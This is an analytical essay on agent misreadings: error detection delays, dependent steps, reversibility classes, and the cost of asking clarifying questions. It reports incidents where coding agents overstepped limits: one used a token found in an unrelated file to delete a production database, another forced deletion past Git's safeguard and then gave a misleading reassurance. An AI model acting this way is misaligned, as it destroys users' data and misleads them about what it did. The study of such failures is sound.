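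Studies of agents' success can also miss misunderstandings. Anthropic's study of expertise counts a session as a verified success when a model judges that the user achieved the goal and there is hard evidence, such as passing tests or saved code. A session in which the agent misread the task could meet this standard if the user hadn't noticed the mistake.

The volume of output may be the hardest of these causes to remove. In the same study, the agent wrote about 2,400 words per prompt on average, which would take around ten minutes to read at an ordinary pace. It wrote about 600 words per prompt in typical sessions with novices and about 3,200 with experts, so the people best able to spot an error have the most to read.

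If agents produce work even slightly faster than a person can check it, a long queue builds up. Suppose the manager has three agents, each of which finishes a piece of work every 20 minutes, and she needs ten minutes to check one piece. Nine pieces arrive every hour and she can check six. After four hours, twelve are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait two hours. She can keep up by skimming, which shortens the looking delay, but then she is more likely to miss that the months are wrong, which lengthens the recognition delay.

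AI output at OpenAI has grown much faster than employees' reading time could. Johnston and colleagues report that the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. People very likely check a smaller share of it now, though they don't need to read all of it, since agents produce a lot of intermediate text.

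One response is to automate the checking. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, reports that the team behind Claude Code still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies on automated review for the product's "outer layers". An automated reviewer can look for bugs in any amount of code, but to notice that the agent misread the user's request, it would need to see the original request and interpret it differently from the agent.

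### How much work goes unwatched

Most runs are over within a minute or two, experienced users seem to intervene more than beginners, and Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible. In a typical interactive coding run, then, someone usually stops a misreading before it gets far. An agent that misreads a request and returns the wrong edit 20 seconds later does its user little more harm than a chatbot would.

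But these percentiles count every run equally, and a long run contains far more work than a short one. A 55-minute run takes as much of the agent's time as 165 runs of 20 seconds. The *SWE-chat* percentiles imply that between one run in ten and one in a thousand lasts longer than ten minutes. Such runs must account for a much larger share of all agent work than of all runs, though we can't tell how large from the percentiles alone.

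A misreading can also go unnoticed after a short run, because the user may overlook it when the run ends and ask for the next piece. A typical Claude Code session has about four prompts, so an error from the first can go unnoticed through three inspections and affect all the work that follows. The users in these studies also work mostly on software, which they can run and test. Anthropic cautions that in fields where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, users may be slower to move from approving actions to monitoring, or may supervise in some other way.

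The data exclude the runs with the least supervision. Anthropic's run lengths cover only interactive sessions, in which a person types to the agent, and Johnston and colleagues also exclude runs started by batch scripts. Anthropic's study of expertise describes the non-interactive use it leaves out as "a substantial share of activity". The software news site InfoQ (2026) describes Claude Code features that start a job on a schedule or in response to an event on GitHub, and an automatic mode in which a classifier decides which actions to allow. If a scheduled job misreads its instructions at 3 a.m., the looking delay lasts until somebody comes to work, even if the run took 40 seconds.

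Long delays are therefore a serious problem for a minority of agent runs, mainly large tasks that take tens of minutes or more, jobs that start with nobody present, and work by several agents that share one reviewer. This minority is probably growing. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. In the short, supervised runs that make up most everyday use, a misreading lasts only if its result looks right to the person checking it.

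## How later steps come to depend on the misreading

The third premise is that many of the steps an agent takes after a misreading depend on the misread point, so someone has to discard and redo them. If the agent would have taken the same steps anyway, a misreading can go unnoticed for 34 steps and waste very little.

### Two meanings of "compounding"

Writers on agents often say that errors compound over a long task, which can mean two things. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* uses the word to mean that small error rates add up from step to step, until an agent that handles short tasks well almost always fails at long ones. Suppose the agent preparing the quarterly report gets each step right 99% of the time, and an error in one step doesn't change the odds of an error in another. The chance of completing 40 steps without an error is 0.99^40, or about 67%. At 69 steps it drops just below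 half.

Every step that depends on a misreading shares the same error, so the quarterly report can be wrong even when no step malfunctions.

A short formula shows why better execution doesn't help. If *m* is the chance that the agent misreads the request, *p* the chance that it carries out any one step correctly, and *n* the number of steps, then the chance of a correct report is

(1 − m) × pⁿ

With a 10% chance of a misreading and 99% reliability on each of 40 steps, the manager gets a correct report about 60% of the time. Raising reliability to 99.9% lifts this to 86%, but even a flawless worker would reach only 90%. As reliability rises, misreadings cause a larger share of the wrong reports, from a quarter at 99% to about three-quarters at 99.9%.

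Repeating the work doesn't help much with a misreading either. It can expose a slip, because two runs seldom make the same slip and their totals will usually disagree. But if both runs misread "quarter" as the calendar quarter, the totals match and the manager has more reason to trust the wrong figure.

*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) shows how an error carries into later steps. Agents worked through simple sums that built on earlier sums, but could see only a limited stretch of their own history. In one run of 64 steps, step 14 was the first where the agent lacked a value it needed. Nineteen steps went wrong because a value was missing, and another 26 because they used a result that was already wrong. The agent made no new arithmetic mistakes. The original fault was a gap in memory rather than a misreading, and nobody repaired it, but the later steps went wrong the same way they would in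 the quarterly report.

An ordinary slip can spread like this too. If the agent counts October twice in step 12, every chart that uses the total will be wrong. Redoing the sum would expose that slip, but no check that shares the agent's reading, such as a test the agent wrote for itself, can expose a misreading. *FALAT* (2026), a method for finding the step that caused a failure, compares a run with outside expectations of what the agent should have done, because signals from the run alone may rest on the same flawed assumption as the failure.

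### Whether agents notice the contradiction

An agent may still come across something that contradicts its reading, such as a sales file labelled "Q3, Aug–Oct". Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for such contradictions in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. The fault entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before the visible failure was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information or plan.

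In 56 of the 95 runs, restarting from an earlier point would not have been enough, because the agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. Likewise, an agent restarted from step 5 of the quarterly report would repeat its mistake unless someone told it which quarter the manager meant.

These figures probably make agents look worse than they are. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failures, so they left out runs in which an agent noticed an early mistake and recovered. Most of the faults were wrong decisions or invented facts rather than misreadings, and a language model labelled them. Still, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites some supporting evidence from a different kind of system. Barrak studied a pipeline with separate agents for planning, carrying out and criticising the work, and found that a flawed plan in the first step was the best predictor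 of failure. The later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

### How many steps are lost

In the quarterly-report job, the agent first uses the wrong months in step 6. Assuming every later step also depends on the months, the manager loses three steps of work if she notices the mistake after step 8, and 34 if she notices after step 39.

If only half of those 34 steps depend on the months, and the others deal with page layout, the company's logo and the recipient list, the loss at step 39 falls to 17 steps. Her loss before then depends on the order in which the agent works.

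| Which of steps 6 to 39 depend on the months | Lost if found after step 8 | After step 20 | After step 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 3 | 15 | 34 |
| Every second step, starting with step 6 | 2 | 8 | 17 |
| The first half (figures first, layout later) | 3 | 15 | 17 |
| The second half (layout first, figures later) | 0 | 0 | 17 |

In the last row, the agent doesn't use the wrong months until step 23, so correcting the misreading before then requires no rework. In the third row, nearly all the damage is done by step 20, so noticing before step 39 saves little unless the manager notices very early. She can therefore have quite different amounts of time to correct a misreading in two jobs of the same length with the same number of dependent steps.

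Large software projects tend to resemble the first row because new code builds on old code. *SWE-Milestone* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop a program through a series of milestones, found that one early mistake can make tests fail across dozens of later milestones. The benchmark has to track which failures are new and which carry over from earlier milestones, because the test results alone don't show the difference.

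### The commitment model

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, begin with almost the same example: an agent spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it realises that the user meant fiscal quarters. They propose a simple model of how the value of a clarification falls as the work proceeds:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

Here *t* is the point in the run when the clarification arrives. VOI, the value of information, is how much the clarification improves the result compared with never receiving it, and VOI(0) is that value before the first step. C(t), the commitment, is the share of the steps taken so far that depend on the missing point. The right-hand side is an upper limit, and the actual value may be lower because fitting new information into half-finished work takes effort and can go wrong.

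After step 8 of the quarterly report, three of the eight steps depend on the months, so C is 3/8 and the clarification keeps at most 63% of its original value. After step 39, 34 of the 39 steps depend on them, so C is 34/39 and the limit is 13%. If only 17 of the 39 steps did, the limit would be 56%.

Gulati and colleagues expect commitment to grow at different rates depending on what information is missing. An agent that doesn't know the goal, such as the form the result should take, goes wrong from the start. An agent that doesn't know which data source to use may find it by exploring, and only some of its steps need the data. A missing constraint, such as a rule about which records to include, may have no visible effect until the agent breaks it.

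This is a useful way to think about the problem, but the formula is too pessimistic in two respects. First, C measures dependence as a share of the steps taken *so far*. If the first step of a 40-step job depends on the missing point, C is immediately 1 and the formula gives a clarification after that step no value, although 39 steps remain. Dividing by the total number of steps in the job would avoid this.

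The model also assumes that the agent can't undo committed steps. This is true of a sent email, but most of the manager's report consists of files. If she explains after step 39 what she meant, the agent can still rebuild the report before sending it. Her explanation then helps the result nearly as much as it would have earlier, but the agent has to repeat 34 steps. The model fits best when the agent has no room to redo its work, or when it has already done something irreversible.

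### The timed-clarification experiment

To measure the effect of delay, Gulati and colleagues used 84 variants of benchmark tasks that lacked some piece of information. They supplied the missing piece at a fixed point in the run, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for it themselves, so the outcome didn't depend on whether they noticed the gap. (A separate part of the study, on when models ask without prompting, matters more for the question of when an agent should interrupt.)

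The variants came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas supplied 36 tasks that require several software tools and take 6 to 20 steps. TheAgentCompany supplied 30 office tasks in a simulated company, which take 6 to 49 steps. SWE-Bench Pro supplied 18 repairs to real software, which take 1 to 121 steps. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash attempted all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 attempted only those from MCP-Atlas.

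Each model tried each variant under seven conditions. It received the complete instructions at the start, never received the missing piece, or received it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. These percentages are relative to the average length of the same model's runs with complete instructions. Three attempts per condition made 6,048 runs in total. The score, pass@3, is the share of model-and-task pairs in which at least one of the three attempts succeeded.

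| When the missing information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal | MCP-Atlas, input | TheAgentCompany, goal | TheAgentCompany, input | SWE-Bench Pro, goal | SWE-Bench Pro, input | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
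| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The clearest result is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as with complete instructions. By 30%, three-quarters of the benefit was gone, and from 70% on, learning the goal made no difference. In one of these tasks, the user wanted data in a spreadsheet-friendly format, and the models chose JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, instead of CSV. When the correction came halfway through, two of three models had to discard three to five actions. When it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

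Missing input did less harm on MCP-Atlas to begin with, and the benefit of supplying it declined more slowly after 10%. In one example, an agent didn't know which database table held the customer records, so it listed the tables, examined their columns and eventually found the right one.

The fiscal quarter fits neither category well. Gulati and colleagues class missing dates and periods as constraints, and their evidence on constraints is thinner. On MCP-Atlas, agents scored 0.12 whether they had the constraint from the start or never received it, so it gave no benefit that a delay could reduce. On TheAgentCompany, they scored zero throughout. Only SWE-Bench Pro shows a decline with delay, and even there, agents that received the constraint at the 90% point did better than agents that never received it.

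### What the tables support

The full results don't support the abstract's stronger claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than none. They include 22 comparisons between a late clarification, at 70% or 90%, and no clarification. The late clarification did better in 12, the same in four and worse in six. The largest deficit, for missing background knowledge on MCP-Atlas, was measured on five pairs of model and task, so a single pair accounts for it. On SWE-Bench Pro, late clarification did better in all eight comparisons.

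Even when information about the goal arrived 90% of the way through a task, it raised the SWE-Bench Pro score from 0.46 to 0.71, about two-thirds of the improvement that complete instructions brought. By the commitment formula, this would mean that no more than a third of the steps taken by then depended on the goal, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the goal shapes everything after it. It seems more likely that the agents redid some of their work. The method may also explain part of the result, because some of these tasks normally take a single step, so the "90%" message arrived at the same moment as the "10%" one.

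Gulati and colleagues conclude that the benefit of clarification declines without a sharp cutoff. They looked for the latest point at which clarification still gave a statistically significant improvement. They found one only for missing goals and constraints, in tasks where the gap would otherwise cause failure, and it came 30% of the way through the task. Because the samples were small, the lack of a significant improvement after that doesn't show that later clarification was useless.

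The goal result on MCP-Atlas comes from 18 pairs, or about 14 successes at 10% and seven at 90%. On SWE-Bench Pro, 18 variants and three models make 54 pairs. The paper assigns each pair to only one of four kinds of information, yet it reports 88 pairs across the four, so some were probably counted more than once. All four models date from 2025. Newer ones may be better at revising their work, or may commit to an approach sooner because they work faster.

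The experiment also measured wasted work by counting steps taken before the clarification that were absent from runs with complete instructions. On TheAgentCompany, waste rose from nothing at 10% to 21.7% of the earlier steps at 90%. On MCP-Atlas it rose from 38.4% to 52.9%, and on SWE-Bench Pro from an average of 0.7 steps to 10.4. These are upper bounds, because a step the fully informed agent didn't need may still have been useful, as when the agent searching for the customer table learned where it was.

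Although these figures are upper bounds, they suggest that the quarterly report is a severe case. By step 39, 87% of its steps depend on the misread months, or 44% if the layout and similar work make up half of the remainder. In the office tasks, which most resemble the report, at least 78% of the steps taken before a very late clarification also appeared in the fully informed runs. Steps such as opening the browser and finding the right page are the same whatever the user meant.

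### When a late correction works

Other evidence also suggests that agents can use late information well. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks with a message that added to, corrected or relaxed the original request. In the condition most like a misreading, the user's first request contained a mistake, which the user corrected 60% of the way through. Without the correction, agents almost never succeeded. With it, Claude Opus 4.5 completed more than half the tasks within about 15 further actions.

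In a second test, Zou and colleagues varied when the message arrived. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through, 57% when it came at 80%, and 14% when it never came. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell only slightly with delay, from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that late messages hurt smaller models more, but their table has identical rows for different models at several points, so it probably contains copying errors and this conclusion is unreliable.

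These results look very different from the MCP-Atlas ones, perhaps because an agent in a browser can usually go back and change a form. But it has to remember to do so. In one task, the user asked whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University was quicker, and by how much, then added that the trip should start from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent took in the message but left the old starting point in the route planner, so its answer was for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it replaced the starting point and calculated both routes again.

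A correction has to reach everything that depends on the misread point. An agent told at step 39 that the manager meant the fiscal quarter may change the title and the main total but leave a chart that still begins in July. Because the report is now partly right, the manager may find the remaining error harder to spot than if everything were wrong.

### The older dispute over late corrections

Software engineers have argued about the cost of late corrections since the 1970s. Barry Boehm's publications of 1976 and 1981 made it a rule of the profession that mistakes in a project's requirements (the statement of what the software should do) cost far more to fix the later someone finds them. *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (Boehm and Basili, 2001) puts the cost of fixing a problem after delivery at "often 100 times" the cost of fixing it during the requirements and design phase. A requirements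 error is the closest equivalent in this literature to a misread request, because programmers may then do excellent work on the wrong thing. The usual explanation for the rising cost is also that later work depends on earlier work. Changing one sentence of the requirements can mean changing hundreds of lines of code, along with the tests and the manual.

Boehm and Basili give a ratio of about 5 to 1, rather than 100 to 1, for small systems that aren't critical. They add that good design can reduce the cost increase even in large systems by confining most fixes to small, self-contained modules.

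Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, questioned whether the effect was general. They found only nine sources that drew on real projects, and in many cases the underlying data was no longer available. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 in which developers had logged their time to the minute. A requirements defect took a median of 13 minutes to fix when reviewers found it in the requirements, 33 minutes when it surfaced as developers combined the parts of the program, and 24 minutes when it surfaced in tests of the whole system. These differences were far smaller than a hundredfold and weren't statistically significant.

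The rise was somewhat steeper among the slowest fixes. At the 90th percentile, requirements defects took 42 minutes in the first review and 126 in system tests. The method may also hide slow fixes, since Menzies and colleagues divided the time for each review or test session equally among the defects it dealt with. They ignored severity, and about a quarter of all fixes were simple changes to documentation. All the teams used the same development process, which aims to remove risks early. Most importantly, the data stop before delivery, where Boehm and Basili's figure begins. Menzies and colleagues answer that the older studies also reported steep increases before delivery, so some sign of them should have appeared in the data. They conclude only that the effect doesn't always hold.

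The dispute matters for agents because it separates how late a misreading is found from how much work depends on it. Applied to agents, Boehm's rule would predict that the effort of fixing a misreading rises steeply in any long job. But in the study by Menzies and colleagues, many late defects took little effort to fix, possibly because modern tools make it easy to change earlier work. A steep rise is most plausible in large jobs with closely connected parts and in work that has already gone to other people. Neither study supplies a multiplier for agents, because both are about the effort human developers spend on fixes, whereas an agent does most of its own rework.

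The way the agent builds the report can also change how much work it takes to correct a dependent step. If the agent keeps the start and end dates in two spreadsheet cells and calculates every total and chart from them, it can correct the quarter at step 39 by changing those cells and rewriting the commentary. If it has typed the totals into the text, it has to find each one, and the manager has to check that it didn't miss any.

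## Which actions can be undone

The fourth premise is that some of an agent's steps have effects that neither the agent nor the user can undo. Whether a step can be undone depends on the setting as well as the action.

The same delete command can have reversible, compensable or irreversible effects. Suppose the agent deletes an old sales file while tidying the manager's folder. If the file goes to a recycle bin, she can restore it in seconds, so the deletion is reversible. If the file is gone but a data supplier will sell her the same figures for a small fee, the deletion is compensable, because she can get an equivalent at a known price. If the file is gone and nobody else has the figures, the deletion is irreversible.

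### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, each with a suggested approval rule.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The agent or user puts the earlier state back exactly | Committing (saving) a change in Git, a program that keeps a project's history |
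| R2, compensable | A known further action leads to an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Adding a table to a database |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or an unlimited amount of work | Closing a browser tab that holds an unfinished draft |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Sending a message to people outside the company |

An action is R1 only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent or user can restore it without anyone else's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed version. Saving a copy beforehand can therefore move a private file edit from R4 to R1, but not if a client has already read the changed figures.

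Waghmare and Sufi applied the classes to 536 agent tools, putting 62.1% in R0 and 21.5% in R4. Of the 203 tools that change anything, more than half (115) are in R4. The labels generally reflect the broadest effect a tool can have, and agents may rarely use it that way, so these counts don't mean that agents often do irreversible things.

The labels are also drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample that included all 31 tools in R1 and moved 30 of them to a higher class, leaving one in R1. Sufi mostly approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, so this wasn't an independent check. Still, it suggests that people readily call an action restorable until they ask who would restore it and who might already have seen the change.

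### The quarterly report in the five classes

Most of the quarterly-report job falls into the two safest classes.

| Steps | What the agent does | Class | What would change the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Reads the sales files | R0 | Moving or renaming the files as it reads them |
| 6 to 39 | Builds the report in its own folder | R1 | Overwriting last quarter's report without keeping a copy |
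| 40 | Emails the report to clients | R4 | Leaving the email in the drafts folder for the manager to send |

Sending a corrected report doesn't bring step 40 down to R2, because the manager can't know what the clients did with the wrong figures or what that will cost. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the sender can later delete the message.

Steps 6 to 39 can be undone, but undoing them would only restore the manager's old files and still leave her without a report. Being able to undo actions limits the harm a misreading does to what already existed, but the work that depended on the misreading is lost either way.

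### Where simple undo fails

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing an action work. In the file tests, they made one edit to stand for the agent's mistake and sometimes a later one to stand for a colleague's work. Restoring the saved copy removed the mistake, but it also erased the colleague's work in every test that included it. A three-way merge, which compares the original with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file as it was.

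Git's usual undo command worked after the agent made an ordinary commit. If another contributor had committed in the meantime, the command removed that person's commit from the current history and left the agent's in place, although the contributor's file remained on disk. When the agent's commit completed a merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost Git's record of the merge.

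In the database tests, adding a table and then deleting it usually left the database as it had been, apart from an empty internal table in some cases. But if someone had added a row to the new table in the meantime, deleting the table destroyed that row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the states before and after would not have detected the loss.

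Even closing a browser tab had different results in different settings. Chromium and Firefox brought back the text in a plain text box when the tab was reopened, while Safari didn't. In an editor for formatted text, the unsaved draft was gone in all three. (The browsers ran under different test conditions, so the browser itself may not explain the difference.)

Waghmare and Sufi chose these cases to test particular claims and used only a few small examples of each, so their results show that undo can fail, but not how often. The results still suggest that the manager should be wary of restoring the whole folder after she finds the wrong quarter. If a colleague has since corrected a client's name in the report, the manager may lose that correction without noticing.

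### Why irreversibility is separate from delay

In steps 6 to 39, the longer the manager takes to notice the mistake, the more work is lost. At step 40 the email goes out, and even if she notices one second later, the clients already have the wrong figures. A fast correction may stop them from acting on the figures, but it can't undo the delivery. For an irreversible step, noticing the mistake beforehand matters most.

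Delay can make a reversible action irreversible. If a recycle bin empties itself after 30 days, a manager who notices a deletion on day 31 can't recover the file, though she could have earlier. A draft can also no longer be restored once someone outside has relied on it.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Crane, the company's founder, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. When it ran into a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it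 to send the command, which deleted the volume in nine seconds.

Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the volume's backups had been deleted along with it, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

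When asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't checked. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but this one fits the events. The agent made a wrong assumption about what its action would affect, rather than misreading a request. Abdelwahab, who gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, agrees that the agent "wasn't told to delete a database".

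The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public collection of AI incidents, has an AI-generated summary that misleadingly attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task". The agent might still have deleted the volume if Crane had explained the staging job more fully, because it lacked a fact about the volume. The case shows how much harm one irreversible step can do, but it is not evidence about misreadings.

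Railway recovered the data, according to a message from Crane dated 27 April and reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The deletion therefore seemed to belong in R4 but was R3, because PocketOS could recover only with help from another company's staff. Crane and his customers still lost days of work to the disruption.

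Whether Railway customers could undo a deletion depended on how they made it. A customer who deleted a volume through the website's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the same deletion through the programming interface that the agent used took effect at once. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, asked Railway for help after deleting the wrong one of two volumes through that interface. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to deletions made through the interface.

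The amount of data deleted is a poor guide to whether it can be recovered. Karakun (2026) describes an agent that published changes that deleted 151 files from one project and 723 from another. The agent then restored both projects from full copies, and nothing was permanently lost.

### A misread request that destroyed work

A first-person account published by Mergify, a software company, comes closer to a true misreading. A developer wanted Claude Code to clean up unused worktrees, which are extra working folders for the same Git project. The agent deleted 29 of them, including some with uncommitted work. Git normally refuses to delete a worktree that contains uncommitted work, but the agent used an option that overrides the refusal. It then reassured the developer that the branches, which hold committed work, had survived, but the uncommitted files could not be recovered from them.

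The request did not define "unused". The developer presumably meant folders nobody needed, but the agent also counted folders with unfinished work. The developer points out that a human colleague would have shown the list of folders first. One sentence of clarification would then have saved the files. The developer could also have stopped the command, but had fallen into the habit of approving whatever the agent proposed.

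This is one person's account of a fairly small loss, and the agent may have understood "unused" correctly but failed to check the folders. Anthropic's internal log of agents' misbehaviour includes another example, in which an agent deleted branches from a shared Git server because of a "misinterpreted instruction". A developer who still has a copy of such branches can often restore them.

Lists of public incidents overstate how often data stays lost, because people rarely write up a deletion that they reversed in ten seconds. Adversa AI, a security company with an interest in alarming cases, lists seven deletions by agents between June and December 2025. The owners recovered all the data in one case (the Replit database, which a rollback restored), some of it in two and none in three. Adversa AI doesn't state the outcome of the seventh.

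### How often the damage lasts

Tang and colleagues' study of 20,574 coding sessions is the strongest evidence that lasting damage is unusual. It combines chat histories that developers published on GitHub with logs from *SWE-chat*. GPT-5.4 extracted 29,896 episodes, and a second pass discarded nearly half of them because their quotations didn't support the claimed failure. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and judged 93% of those 200 genuine.

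In just over a quarter of the episodes, about 4,300, the agent misread the user's intent. In one, a developer asked why the second slide of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took the question as a complaint and changed the shape of the slides, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in widescreen landscape. The edit was easy to reverse.

Across all kinds of failure, the developer lost only effort or trust in 90.50% of episodes, and misreadings probably did less damage than average. A quarter of the episodes with faulty code damaged the project or another system, accounting for just over half of all damaging episodes. Only about 5% of episodes without faulty code did such damage.

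The chance of lasting damage depended heavily on what the agent had changed. The counts below follow from the percentages Tang and colleagues report.

| What the agent damaged | Damaging episodes | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code or task at hand | 1,040 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Other project files or the project's history | 254 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The computer's setup | 29 | 1 | 3.4% |
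| Systems outside the project | 49 | 5 | 10.2% |

These shares are rough because the third column has only 11 cases. Still, damage outside the project was about a hundred times as likely to be hard to reverse as damage to the code the agent was working on. In one such case, a developer wanted to let users log in without passwords, and the agent's changes destroyed existing users' data. In most of the 11 cases, the agent exceeded its authority, so misunderstandings may account for few of them.

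Agents working from the command line, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, reached external systems in 7.82% of their damaging episodes, compared with 1.60% for agents inside a code editor. The two settings also involved different agents and different tasks, so delegation may not be the cause, but the pattern fits the idea that agents with broader tasks touch more things that are hard to restore.

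The low overall figure partly reflects the developers' vigilance. When an episode was visibly resolved, it was nearly always because the developer objected or, in 5.52% of cases, took over the work. Tang and colleagues warn that the result doesn't prove agents are safe, because developers caught many problems before they could spread. This kind of supervision works well for edits to a draft, but it would have done little about a nine-second deletion.

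Because the study counts only visible objections, it also misses file losses that nobody noticed. The experts checked the severity labels, the least reliable in the study, on just 100 episodes. At a rate of 0.07%, a sample that size would most likely contain no hard-to-reverse damage, so the check provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of the label that matters most here. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on 500 sessions with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of hard-to-reverse damage stayed below 2%. This supports the view that such damage is rare but doesn't confirm a figure as low as 0.07%.

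Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The estimate comes from a sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, and it includes irreversible actions whether or not the user wanted them. Step 40 would count as irreversible even if the report covered the right quarter.

Claude labeled each call separately and couldn't tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where agents make many small edits, so the share could well be higher in work that is mostly messages, bookings or payments. Anthropic cautions that a single error can have significant consequences even when risky actions are rare.

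Even when only a small share of actions are irreversible, a large share of jobs can also include one. If every step had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, more than a quarter of 40-step jobs would include at least one such step. These steps probably cluster in certain kinds of job, so the true share may be lower. In the quarterly report job, only one of the 40 steps is irreversible, but the agent takes that step every time it completes the job.

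### What a rare loss adds to the average

Expected cost is the average cost over many misreadings. If *q* is the share of misreadings that cause irreversible harm, *L* the average cost of those, and *c* the average cost of the rest, then

expected cost = (1 − q) × c + q × L

Suppose that, out of 1,000 misreadings, 999 waste half an hour each and one destroys data that takes 1,000 hours to rebuild. The ordinary misreadings waste about 500 hours altogether, so the irreversible one accounts for two-thirds of the lost time. Someone who looked only at typical misreadings would miss this case.

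The formula also shows how large the rare loss must be to matter as much as all the ordinary ones. The table again uses the invented half-hour for an ordinary misreading. The 0.07% rate in the first row comes from the coding study and covers all kinds of failure. The other two rates are invented.

| Share of misreadings with irreversible harm | Average loss at which that harm equals all the ordinary cost |
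|---|---|
| 0.07% | About 714 hours |
| 1% | About 50 hours |
| 10% | 4.5 hours |

In supervised programming, then, most of the harm from misreadings is probably wasted time, unless the rare losses are enormous. An agent that regularly emails clients or moves money may be closer to the bottom row, where an irreversible mistake has to do only about half a working day's worth of damage to matter as much as everything else.

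An average may still understate how much these losses matter to whoever bears them. A large company that delegates thousands of jobs a day can treat an occasional loss as a running expense. A business like PocketOS may not survive permanently losing its customers' bookings, so it has reason to spend more on prevention than the average loss would justify. The people harmed, like the travellers who arrived to collect cars that Saturday, may also have had no part in the decision to use an agent.

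## When a question is worth the interruption

The agent preparing the quarterly report could have asked which quarter the manager meant. But if it asked about everything it might have misread, she would have to stay at her desk answering questions, so it needs a way to tell which ones are worth her time.

### The asking threshold

A question costs the user something every time, even when the agent would have guessed right. A misreading costs something only when it happens. So the agent should ask when

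chance of a misreading × loss the question avoids > cost of asking

Dividing both sides by the loss gives the threshold, the chance of a misreading above which a question pays for itself:

threshold = cost of asking ÷ loss the question avoids

Suppose the manager needs half a minute to read and answer a question. If a chatbot misreads "third-quarter total", she needs about a minute to correct it, so asking saves time on average only when the chance of a misreading is above 50%. If an agent's misreading would waste an hour of work, that threshold falls to about 0.8%, so an agent that is 99% sure which quarter she means should still ask.

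On these figures, the chatbot should never ask about the quarter. There are only two readings, so if it picks the likelier one, it has at most a 50% chance of being wrong.

| Situation | Loss from a misreading | Cost of asking | Ask if the chance of a misreading exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot gives a total | 1 minute | Half a minute | 50% |
| Agent builds the report | 1 hour | Half a minute | 0.8% |
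| Agent builds and sends the report | 10 hours of apologies and corrections | Half a minute | 0.08% |
| Agent builds the report while the manager is away | 1 hour | 8 hours of waiting | Never |

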